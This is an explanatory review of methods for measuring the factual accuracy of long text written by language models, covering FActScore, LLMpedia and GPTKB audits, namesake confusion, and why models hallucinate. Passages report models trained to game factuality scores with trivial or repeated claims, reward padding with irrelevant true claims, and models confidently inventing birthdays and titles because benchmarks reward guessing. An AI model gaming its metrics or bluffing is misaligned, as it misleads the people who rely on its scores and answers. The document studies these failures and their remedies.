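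Wikipedia's prose covers more facts than a table of triples, but a fact can still be missing from the page that the checker consults. Zhao and colleagues describe a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked the claim as unsupported because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it, although the film's page does.

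Min and colleagues looked more closely at 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it writes. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven counted as errors because the relevant page left out something it should have included if the claim were true. Three were mistakes by the annotators, typically because the fact appeared only on another page. A missing mention can be reasonable evidence against a claim that an actor appeared in a famous film, since the actor's page and the film's page would probably both mention it, but it is much weaker evidence against a claim about a village with a three-sentence article.

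To measure how much the source matters, Amatya and colleagues checked the claims in biographies from several versions of one model against web search results, then against each person's Wikipedia article. For the versions that wrote at length, precision was about 20 points lower with Wikipedia, and their ranking changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

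Web search can't settle every claim either. Song and colleagues searched extensively but could neither confirm nor refute the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. LLMpedia's precision excludes such claims, which avoids lowering a model's score for obscure truths. But a model could then fill an article with inventions that nobody can check and keep a precision of 100%.

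### How often do judges agree with people?

Min and colleagues reported that their best automatic estimator came within 2 points of human scores. That figure compares totals, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. People found 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims and 58.3% of ChatGPT's to be supported, so deciding each claim by coin toss would miss by only 7.5 and 8.3 points. One of the estimators, a small Llama model given Wikipedia passages, missed by 14.1 and 17.1. It was presumably better than a coin toss at judging individual claims, but most of its errors went in the same direction. A small error in the total is therefore weak evidence that an estimator's individual verdicts are right.

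Later studies compared verdicts claim by claim:

| Method | Claims compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 786 | 70% |
| SAFE | 786 | 84% |
| BAFE | 786 | 89% |
| VeriScore | 300 | 84% |
| LLMpedia, Wikipedia evidence | 99 | 88% |
| LLMpedia, web evidence | 30 | 84% |

The top three figures come from Zhao and colleagues, whose annotators could use the whole internet, so FActScore's low agreement reflects its reliance on Wikipedia as well as its judge's mistakes. The VeriScore figure comes from Amatya and colleagues, two of whom labelled the claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its scores are probably too low. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, found the same tendency to reject valid claims. But when Min and colleagues used ChatGPT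 as the judge in 2023, it erred mostly by accepting unsupported claims.

People also disagree with one another, which limits how closely an automatic judge can be expected to match them. Amatya and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to 78% of the claims, and both thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims. In *NewsBench*, agreement between expert evaluators was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Biographies seem to be easier. Min and colleagues' annotators agreed on 88 to 96% of claims, depending on the model.

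LLMpedia's check is weaker evidence than its 88% agreement rate suggests. A single annotator saw each claim with the judge's verdict and said whether the verdict was correct, which makes agreement more likely than in a blind check. The Wikipedia sample had 33 claims for each verdict, and the annotator agreed with 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 27 of the "refuted" and 31 of the "unverifiable". Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The web sample had ten claims for each verdict, so the reported 93.3% agreement on supported claims is impossible. The annotator reportedly called only 24 Wikipedia claims refuted in total, yet agreed with 27 "refuted" verdicts.

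Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out. That may hold in a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, but it is not safe to assume in the real audit. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unverifiable. If 4 in 33 "supported" verdicts are wrong, the true rate falls by about 8 points. Correcting errors among the other verdicts could add back at most about 2, leaving a true rate of roughly 62%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on so few claims. The false rate is even more sensitive to such errors, and would almost triple if one in 33 "supported" verdicts should have been "refuted".

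### Raising a score without adding knowledge

These formulas weight every claim equally, so a model can score well by stating the obvious. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this. One version of Mistral-7B wrote uninformative statements about people, and another repeated easy facts in different words. For a footballer, such a text might say that he is a professional player, belongs to a squad and plays in a league. Mistral-7B's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for the uninformative texts and 78.0% for the repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, reached 82.2% after training to be uninformative.

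Their remedy is a filter between the splitting and the checking. It starts with a list $H$ of statements that are true of almost anyone in the test, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". Each claim $c$ then receives the weight

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

A claim that is nearly certain given the list has a weight close to zero, while a claim about a specific date or prize has a high weight. The filter selects claims so that none implies another and their total weight is as high as possible. With the filter, ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, uninformative texts 36.2% and repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's uninformative texts fell to 0.7%.

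Unless the program removes duplicates first, a model can inflate its F1@K score by repeating one correct fact, because a text that states one true fact $K$ times has perfect precision and perfect recall. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) nevertheless adopts F1@K partly because ordinary accuracy scores can be inflated in this way.

Splitting text into claims creates some duplicates even when the writer didn't intend any. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world. If only the last claim is doubtful, the sentence scores 75%. The effect on ordinary text seems small, though. When *DnDScore* (2024) applied the *CORE* filter to remove duplicate claims, scores mostly changed by less than two points.

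Padding is a greater risk when developers train a model to raise its score. Amatya and colleagues tested a training method whose reward grew with the number of supported claims, and found that true but irrelevant claims also raised the reward. Such claims appeared in about two fifths of the long responses, regardless of training method. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general questions. The true drops are probably smaller, because annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals.

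### True claims, false portrait

A biography can have a FActScore of 100% even if it describes someone who never existed. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had a model write a biography of "Dick Hanley", a name shared by a swimmer born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. The model described one man with the swimmer's birth and the other man's death. The text scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

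Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, groups claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best fits each group and checks the group only against that person's page. One biography of John Hemming combined details of three men, and its score fell from 100% to 71%. Across biographies by two open models, D-FActScore was 8 to 16% lower than FActScore.

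Chiang and Lee made their test deliberately difficult by using 500 names that Wikipedia lists for several people, 4.6 on average, and giving the models passages that often described more than one of them. The results therefore show a fault in the scoring, but they don't measure how often a model confuses namesakes when it writes from its weights alone. LLMpedia's check against a single Wikipedia article should catch many of these confusions. Its web check is more likely to miss them because it combines up to three pages found by name, which could describe different people.

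### Recall without a complete list

A text can also mislead by omission. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen.

F1@K measures recall against a number of claims, $K$, rather than a full list of the facts that a text should contain. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that the tested models produced, which was 26 for biographies, while Amatya and colleagues used 20. A biography with 20 supported claims has a recall of 0.77 when $K$ is 26 and 1 when $K$ is 20. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, which can lower $K$ but not raise it. Amatya and colleagues found that adding or removing models from the comparison could change the F1@K of identical responses by more than 0.1.

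A single $K$ also requires as many facts about a minor official as about Napoleon. Any supported facts count, so twenty about Mary I's childhood would earn full recall at $K = 20$. This also gives longer answers an advantage, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, even where a short answer would serve the reader better.

Some researchers have returned to checking text against lists of reference facts. According to *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), a 2025 method called VeriFact compiles such a list for each long response. The list can reveal omissions, such as a queen's accession missing from her biography. But it contains only the facts its compilers found, and comparing a response with it measures recall of those facts rather than of the facts stored in the model.

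## How much of what a model writes about an entity is true?

When Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023, people could confirm only about half of the claims in biographies written by InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and scores were lower for more obscure people. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) describes WildHallucinations, a test from 2024, as targeting little-known facts and requiring long answers. Scores rose quickly. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100-word biographies of 183 people from Min and colleagues' test and found support for about 94.5% of the claims, although they also searched more widely for evidence than Min and colleagues had.

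The strongest models of late 2026 have improved further, at least on direct questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, but doesn't penalise declining to answer. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, and 100 is the maximum. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. However, the largest audits of open-ended output cover older or smaller models.

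### Three audits and three meanings of "false"

The audits of GPTKB, GPTKB v1.5 and LLMpedia each checked a sample of a model's output with another language model as the judge.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | LLMpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini |
| Sample | 1,000 triples | 100 triples per layer | Up to ten claims from each of 567 articles |
| Evidence | Five web snippets | Five web snippets | The subject's Wikipedia article |
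| Confirmed | 31% | 75% | 68.4% |
| Undecided | 61% "plausible" | 5.5% "plausible" | 30.5% "unverifiable" |
| Rejected | 1% "implausible", 7% "false" | 19.5% "false" | 1.2% "refuted" |

The last two rows are hard to compare because their judges chose from different sets of answers. For GPTKB, Hu and colleagues searched the web for each triple's subject and object together and had the judge decide whether the snippets implied the triple. GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time if every triple judged plausible is true, and 31% of the time if none of them is.

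The limits of web search probably explain only some of the merely plausible triples. Hu and colleagues also compared three models on about 20,000 entities each. The search confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples, 69% of those from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% of those from GPT-4o. The stronger models' entities were only somewhat better known, with 88% of GPT-4o's in Wikidata compared with 78% of GPT-4o-mini's. If the web simply lacked the evidence, the search should have confirmed nearly as few of the stronger models' triples. Many of GPT-4o-mini's plausible triples are probably wrong or too vague to confirm.

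Some of the entities in GPTKB were invented. The search verified 74% of the names, another 9% seemed plausible, and 17% could not be verified. Fictional characters were verified less often than real people. The crawl collected "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", and also "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". Once a numbered name is in the text, the next number is a likely continuation.

GPT-4.1 did much better in version 1.5, with 75% of triples confirmed. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* breaks the result down by field, from 75.7% for locations to 67.5% for sports. It highlights politics, where the judge called 27.3% of triples false and none plausible, and suggests that the model reflects polarised political discourse. Chance is a simpler explanation, since 8 true and 3 false triples would give exactly these percentages.

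The audit also includes a check by hand. The researchers went through random triples until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct:

- In 32 cases, the object was wrong, usually something related to the right answer. GPT-4.1 named William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, for example. McKinley did serve in Congress, but for the 17th district, and he died in 1901.
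- In 9 cases, the subject did not exist, was ambiguous or was very obscure, such as a British Army officer named John Stewart who died in 1811.
- In 9 cases, the relation made no sense. The television series *Connections* "has method" tt0078588, which is its identification number in a film database.

The last group probably comes from the automatic merging of relation names, so the model's own accuracy may be a few points above the 75% figure. A typical error, like those in the first group, has a real subject, a sensible relation and a wrong but related answer, which makes it hard for a reader to notice.

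### How obscurity affects the supported share

LLMpedia's figure of 68.4% covers only subjects that have a Wikipedia page. Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 random articles by GPT-5-mini, and 567 of the subjects had one. (Their companion paper gives the same figure without this condition.) For the other 433 subjects, they used a list of 133 selected web domains, which provided usable evidence for 311. That evidence supported 57.6% of the claims and refuted 0.6%. Across all 1,000 articles, counting the 122 subjects without evidence as unsettled, sources support about 57% of what GPT-5-mini wrote and contradict about 1%.

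The supported share fell steadily as the crawl moved away from its seed, Vannevar Bush:

| Steps from seed | Articles checked | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 | 56% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
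| 6 | 102 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The 94% comes from ten articles, but the fall from 84.6% to 56.0% is large enough to take seriously. Distance from the seed is a rough measure of obscurity, but other comparisons give similar results. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims about the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia topics. Saeed and Razniewski also compared subjects that all three models had written about with subjects from each model's own list. The supported share dropped from 88.6% to 78.6% for GPT-5-mini, from 85.8% to 77.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 79.1% to 64.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. The refuted share hardly changed in any of these comparisons.

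### Are the unverifiable claims knowledge?

In the main paper on LLMpedia, the refuted share stays at or below 2% at every depth, while the unverifiable share grows as Wikipedia's coverage shrinks. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that "evaluation cannot reach the knowledge it does encode". They are more cautious in the abstract of the companion paper, where they write that the unverifiable claims are either knowledge of the long tail or plausible hallucination, and that "the evidence cannot tell". Later in that paper, however, they return to the main paper's conclusion.

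The cautious version is right, because a low refuted share is compatible with very different amounts of error. A judge can refute a claim only if the source says something incompatible with it. Suppose that a share $q$ of all claims is true, that Wikipedia confirms a share $c$ of the true ones, and that it contradicts a share $d$ of the false ones. Then

$$\text{supported} = q\,c \qquad\qquad \text{refuted} = (1-q)\,d$$

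The audit measures the two left-hand sides, but there are three unknowns on the right. Both of the following cases would produce LLMpedia's results:

| | Nearly everything is true | One claim in five is false |
|---|---|---|
| True claims ($q$) | 98% | 80% |
| True claims that Wikipedia confirms ($c$) | 69.8% | 85.5% |
| False claims that Wikipedia contradicts ($d$) | 60% | 6% |
| Supported | 68.4% | 68.4% |
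| Refuted | 1.2% | 1.2% |

If the judge made no mistakes, between 68.4% and 98.8% of the claims are true. The range is 56% to 99% at six steps from the seed.

False claims about obscure subjects are harder to refute because fewer sources describe those subjects. A well-known person's page would contradict a wrong birth year, but no source would contradict a made-up renovation of a village church that none of them describes. The share of claims refuted could therefore stay flat as subjects become more obscure, even if the model invented more. The companion paper also warns that some subjects may not exist.

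The web check of the article on the ACL's annual meeting showed that some of the unsettled claims are true. Even the article on Bush, who has a detailed Wikipedia page, had three unsettled claims out of ten.

But there are also signs that the model invents some of the unverifiable claims. In a preliminary test, Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write a fact sheet about each subject before the article, listing only facts to which it assigned a confidence of at least 0.75. With the standard prompt, the share of unverifiable claims fell from 6.0% to 3.4%, and the share of refuted claims from 4.5% to 3.6%. The drop in unverifiable claims would be less expected if they were solid knowledge. However, the fact sheet may also have shifted the articles towards well-documented facts, which would have the same effect. Letting the model reason more before writing made the articles less precise, apparently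 because it added speculative detail.

The hand check of GPTKB v1.5 suggests the same. Of the 50 triples that people could not verify, 32 had a wrong object, and at most 9 could have been correct facts about obscure subjects. These proportions don't carry over directly to LLMpedia, because a person searching the web can confirm many claims that a single Wikipedia page can't, so the claims still unverified after a web search will include a larger share of errors. The share of true claims among LLMpedia's unverifiable ones is unknown, and finding it would require taking a random sample and researching each claim in archives, local sources and other languages.

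### Why one audit found no decline

In GPTKB v1.5, the share of confirmed triples did not fall noticeably across the layers, even though the entities became rarer in Wikidata. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* takes this as a strong indication that the model's knowledge extends well into the long tail. This result contrasts with LLMpedia's, possibly because the two audits differ in several ways.

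The two checks also used different evidence. The check for version 1.5 used web searches for the subject and object together, which find pages that mention both, however obscure they are. LLMpedia's check relied on the subject's own Wikipedia page. Pages about obscure subjects tend to be short and confirm fewer claims, so the share of claims counted as supported would fall even if the model stayed equally accurate. Searching for both terms can also err in the model's favour, because a page that mentions McKinley and Ohio's congressional districts might lead a careless judge to accept the wrong district.

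Evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues used the same kind of search for the first GPTKB and found that quality fell with depth. That crawl used the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model may know more about obscure entities, in which case the decline would start beyond ten layers. Hu and colleagues expect hallucinations in larger models to start further into the long tail but not disappear, so they doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem.

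The two tasks also require different amounts of output. A model listing triples can stop after five or ten, or return none, whereas LLMpedia's prompt required a full article about every subject. GPT-4.1 produced an average of 16 triples per entity, so it may rarely have had to go beyond the facts it could recall reliably.

Finally, the audit covered only 100 triples per layer. At 75%, the margin of error for each layer is about 8 points either way, so the audit could have missed a moderate decline, though it is very unlikely to have missed one as steep as LLMpedia's.

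### Does an exam score overstate a model's knowledge?

Both audits compare their results with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. GPT-4.1 scores 90.2% on MMLU, compared with 75% in the audit of its triples. Saeed and Razniewski compare GPT-5-mini's 68.4% with flagship models' MMLU scores, which are above 90%, and report a gap of more than 21 points. They conclude that benchmarks overstate how reliable models are when writing at length.

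MMLU differs from a crawl in its format and its subjects. It gives four possible answers to each question, so a model can recognise the right one or eliminate the others, and blind guessing scores 25%. If a model knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed the rest at random, its score would be $k + (1-k)/4$, so a score of 90.2% would mean that it knew about 87%. This correction is small, and the difference in subjects is more important. MMLU covers standard academic material, some of which requires reasoning, while a crawl covers albums, villages and minor officials, so a model could easily do well on one and badly on the other.

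The 21-point gap also depends on how one counts the unverifiable claims. LLMpedia's precision, which leaves them out, is 97.1% for the same articles, or about 7 points above 90%. Neither figure can be fairly compared with an MMLU score, because MMLU has an answer key and therefore no unverifiable answers. Saeed and Razniewski describe the gap as a coverage problem and not a hallucination problem, but this weakens the gap as evidence against benchmarks. If the unverifiable claims are mostly true, GPT-5-mini is about as reliable as its exam results suggest.

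A more informative test would turn a sample of the model's own claims into exam questions and measure how often the model picks the answer it had written. That would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the subject matter.

### Longer texts contain more errors

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, changing only the length in the prompt. The share of supported claims fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other entities, such as the Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

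These drops look small because the average still includes the early, reliable claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has nearly five times as many supported claims as a 100-word one, but almost nine times as many unsupported ones. The additional 400 words have an error rate of about 10.5%, compared with 5.5% for the first 100.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that early errors lead to later ones. They coded each claim as supported or unsupported and correlated its status with that of later claims. The correlation was about 0.1 for the next claim and close to zero beyond that. They also planted errors. For the actor Harrison Ford, for example, they changed the birth date in the opening sentence from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943 and let GPT-4o continue. On average, this kind of change lowered the precision of the first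 sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the second sentence dropped only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the text after the first sentence as a whole became slightly more accurate. However, a wrong birth date doesn't affect much else in a biography. An error about who the person is, such as confusing two namesakes, could have more serious consequences, and the experiment provides little evidence about such errors.

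The second explanation was that a model becomes less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a section of varying length about a person's early life, then 200 words about their career, and scored only the career section. Its precision was 92.5% after about 100 words and 92.3% after about 400. When the first section was about the person's private life instead, precision rose slightly as that section got longer.

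That left the third explanation, that the model runs out of facts. The test compared two ways of having GPT-4o write 400 words on early life and 400 on career. In one, each topic got its own response. In the other, both responses gave 200 words to each topic. Splitting the responses between topics raised precision from 86.0% to 88.3%. With personal life in place of career, precision rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. So a long text loses less precision if it moves to a new topic before using up the well-known facts about the old one.

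The result fits the explanation, but missing evidence is a problem here too and may account for part of the decline. The method counts every unsupported claim as an error, and details about someone's childhood that only appear in the fourth paragraph are harder to confirm even when they are true. In at least one example, though, the model was clearly at fault. It wrote in a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru that he served as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010, but in the 200-word version it wrote that he was appointed in 2009.

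Length may also affect comparisons between encyclopedias. On the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia topics, the supported share was 86.0% for LLMpedia and 79.1% for Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Saeed and Razniewski take this as evidence that text that stays close to Wikipedia's wording is not necessarily more accurate. But Grokipedia's articles may contain more obscure details because they are longer, averaging about 7,400 words compared with about 2,000 for LLMpedia.

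### Why a model keeps writing when it runs out of facts

A model that has no more facts often keeps writing instead of stopping or saying that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give two reasons for this, one from each stage of training.

The first concerns base models, which learn to imitate the distribution of their training text. Consider a simpler task, in which a program receives a list of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and has to sort them. A language model can do this job if one treats a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that rarely generates errors must give most of them very little probability, so it would also be good at sorting. It follows that if the training data does not allow reliable sorting, the model will generate errors. Kalai and colleagues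 prove that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of generated statements that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which should be small after this kind of training. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the second term is small too. If the model sorts 10% of statements wrongly, errors will make up close to 20% or more of what it generates.

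Birthdays are a good example because a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, the way it can learn to spell a word by generalising from other words. Under the theory, the error rate on such patternless facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. That share is a standard estimate of how much a sample has missed, because if many birthdays appear only once, many others probably never appear at all. So if 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This fits the effect of obscurity in the audits, since most facts about a little-known person appear once or not at all.

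The theorem does not make errors inevitable, since a model that always answers "I don't know" makes none, although it imitates human writing poorly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result from 2024, that no computable model can be free of hallucinations on all possible inputs. But that proof doesn't imply that errors must be frequent in ordinary biographies.

The second reason is that later training and testing reward guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student who bluffs in an exam. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. Three well-known models each made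 up a title when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that training on people's preferences can make matters worse, because raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to change how the main benchmarks are scored. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p - \lambda(1-p)$, which is positive only if

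$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. *AA-Omniscience* appears to use this penalty, which changes the ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%, and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it did not get right, so it was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. Counting only right answers would put Fable 5.1 first, although it made more than four times as many errors.

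The trade-off also appears between versions of one model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy was slightly lower.

In open-ended writing, a model can also leave out a birthday it doesn't know without saying so. But the conventions of a biography and a required length discourage such omissions. A scoring method that rewards the number of supported claims does too, since a doubtful claim may turn out to be right.

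### Do models become vaguer when they know less?

Someone who isn't sure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born might say "somewhere in Australia". The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers try to be informative and to say only what they have grounds for. When the two aims conflict, a speaker can fall back on a more general statement. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether language models do this.

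The researchers took facts of eight kinds from LAMA's Wikidata questions, such as places of birth and company headquarters, and replaced the real subjects with invented names of a similar background. The substitute for Peiper, for instance, had to sound Australian. They used Pythia models, whose training text is public, so they could check which names appeared in it. Depending on the kind of fact, the real names in a sample typically appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in that text, and the invented ones at most twice.

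When the models completed sentences like "Allan Peiper was born in", they nearly always gave a specific answer, even for invented people, for whom no specific birthplace can be correct. A model's first word might commit it to a specific answer, so Srinivas and colleagues also measured the probability the models assigned to complete answers, both specific (such as a wrong city) and general (such as "his hometown"). The smallest models assigned higher probability to the general answers, but the larger ones favored the specific ones. A longer introduction to the person strengthened this tendency, even when the person was invented.

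This is good evidence about base models, but weaker evidence about the models people use now. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was not trained in conversation. It continues text, and in ordinary writing "was born in" is nearly always followed by a place name, so "his hometown" is an odd continuation even when the writer knows very little. Pythia's internal computations differed between real and invented names, so the models had the information they would need to give a vaguer answer. A chat model could learn to use that information, and Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate shows that a model can at least learn to decline to answer.

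GPT-4o's biographies of Kakru suggest that a model can write vaguely and still get specific facts wrong. The longer version praises the judge's commitment to justice and fairness, which would suit almost any judge, and gives the wrong year for the appointment.

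## Do free text and direct questions reveal the same knowledge?

An audit of free text estimates how many of a model's statements are true. It doesn't show whether the model would give the same facts when asked directly, or whether its answers to direct questions would stay the same in a longer text. To find out, researchers test the same model on the same fact in several forms.

### Five facts, asked alone and together

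The closest comparison is SLAQ, a test from ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half with many page views and half with few. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long query for the same five facts. For the Punic Wars, the short questions include when the First Punic War took place and who the famous Carthaginian general of the Second was. The long query is an instruction to discuss the wars, covering all five points in order.

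A judge model marked each of the 3,000 facts as right or wrong in both forms. Let $S_k$ be 1 if the model gets fact $k$ right when asked about it alone, and $L_k$ be 1 if it gets the fact right in the long answer. Otherwise they are 0. With $N$ facts, the two accuracies and the alignment are

$$F_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k S_k \qquad F_L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k L_k \qquad \text{Align} = \text{share of facts with } S_k = L_k$$

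Alignment compares the correctness of the short and long answers, not their content. If a model dates the First Punic War to 264–243 BCE in the short answer and to 264–241 AD in the long one, the fact counts as aligned because both answers are wrong.

The 16 models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and nearly all had an alignment of 73 to 78%. Most got 30 to 50% of the facts right in either form, and all but the two smallest did better when they answered one question at a time. The following illustration uses round numbers within those ranges, with $F_S$ at 45%, $F_L$ at 40% and alignment at 75%:

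| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when asked alone** | 30% | 15% |
| **Wrong when asked alone** | 10% | 45% |

When this model has to give five facts together, it misses a third of those it can give individually. It also gets some facts right only in the long answer. Two unrelated sets of answers with these accuracies would match on 51% of the facts, so the 75% alignment is only 24 percentage points above chance.

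ul Islam and colleagues put most weight on another measure, signed alignment. It gives each fact 1 point if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if they differ, and then takes the average. All 16 models scored below zero, from −0.01 to −0.51. But the points for a fact always equal $S_k + L_k - 1$, so the average is simply

$$\text{Align}_\pm = F_S + F_L - 1$$

Signed alignment therefore gives no information about agreement beyond the two accuracies. It is negative whenever those accuracies sum to less than 100%, as expected for small models on a test where half the topics are obscure.

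Because the alignment scores fell in a narrow range, the researchers also called this level of consistency an intrinsic property of modern models that scale does not improve. That conclusion is too strong to draw from models of this size, because a model that got 95% of the facts right in each form would have to match on at least 90% of them.

SLAQ's long query is also only partly open-ended, because it specifies which five facts to give and the model doesn't have to choose what to mention. A fact that the model leaves out still counts as wrong, so the scores don't distinguish omissions from errors. A request such as "Tell me about the Punic Wars" would presumably lead to many more omissions, which would make $F_L$ a poor measure of what the model knows.

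### Why do later facts come out worse?

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth. This may be because keeping track of several requests places a growing load on the model, as ul Islam and colleagues suggest. The later questions may also be harder even when asked alone, since a model that writes five questions from an article may well start with the central facts and end with details. Comparing the accuracy of the short answers at each position would test this, but the published breakdown by position covers only the long answers.

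Right answers also came in runs. After four right answers in a row, accuracy on the next fact was 57%, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong answers, it was 24%, compared with 45%. The researchers call this momentum and take it as a sign that errors lead to more errors.

Runs like these would appear even if no answer affected the next. Suppose a model gets 70% of facts right on well-known topics and 10% on obscure ones, with equal numbers of each, so its overall accuracy is 40%. Four right answers in a row make it almost certain that the topic is well known, so the chance of a fifth is about 70%. Three wrong answers in a row suggest an obscure topic, and the chance that the next is right falls to about 12%. SLAQ mixes popular and obscure topics by design, so it should show this pattern. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with planted errors is better evidence on whether mistakes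 spread, and it found little sign that they do.

### Do both forms use the same parts of the model?

ul Islam and colleagues also looked inside four small Qwen models. From each they took 30 facts that the model got right in both forms and 30 that it got right in only one. They switched off the models' components one at a time and measured how much this lowered the score of each token in the answer. The components were attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The researchers then collected the most important components until these recovered 90% of the original score.

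The sets of components for the short and long answers overlapped somewhat more when both answers were right (31.6% of all the components in the two sets were shared) than when only one was (27.2%). A classifier using six measures of similarity told these two groups of facts apart 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best single measure was the similarity between the attention heads' importance rankings for the two answers.

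When a model gets a fact right in both free text and the answer to a direct question, its processing tends to be more similar across the two. It's less clear that different processing causes the failures. When only one answer is right, the two answers usually contain different words, and producing different words could itself involve different components. A fairer comparison would include facts that the model got wrong in the same words both times.

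### Free facts compared with other formats

In *KGQuiz*, Bai, Feng and colleagues (2024) prompted models with "Tell me some facts about" an entity, which leaves the choice of facts to the model. They compared this with four other formats: true-or-false questions, multiple choice, filling a blank, and correcting an error in a chain of linked facts. The questions came from three knowledge bases: YAGO (encyclopedic facts), ConceptNet (common sense) and UMLS (biomedicine).

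The ranking of the ten models depended heavily on the format. GPT-3.5-turbo came first on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions for all three knowledge bases. Curie, a much smaller OpenAI model, was near the bottom on both, with average ranks of 8.7 and 9.3 out of ten. But on free facts, Curie had the best average rank, 2.7, just ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo at 2.8.

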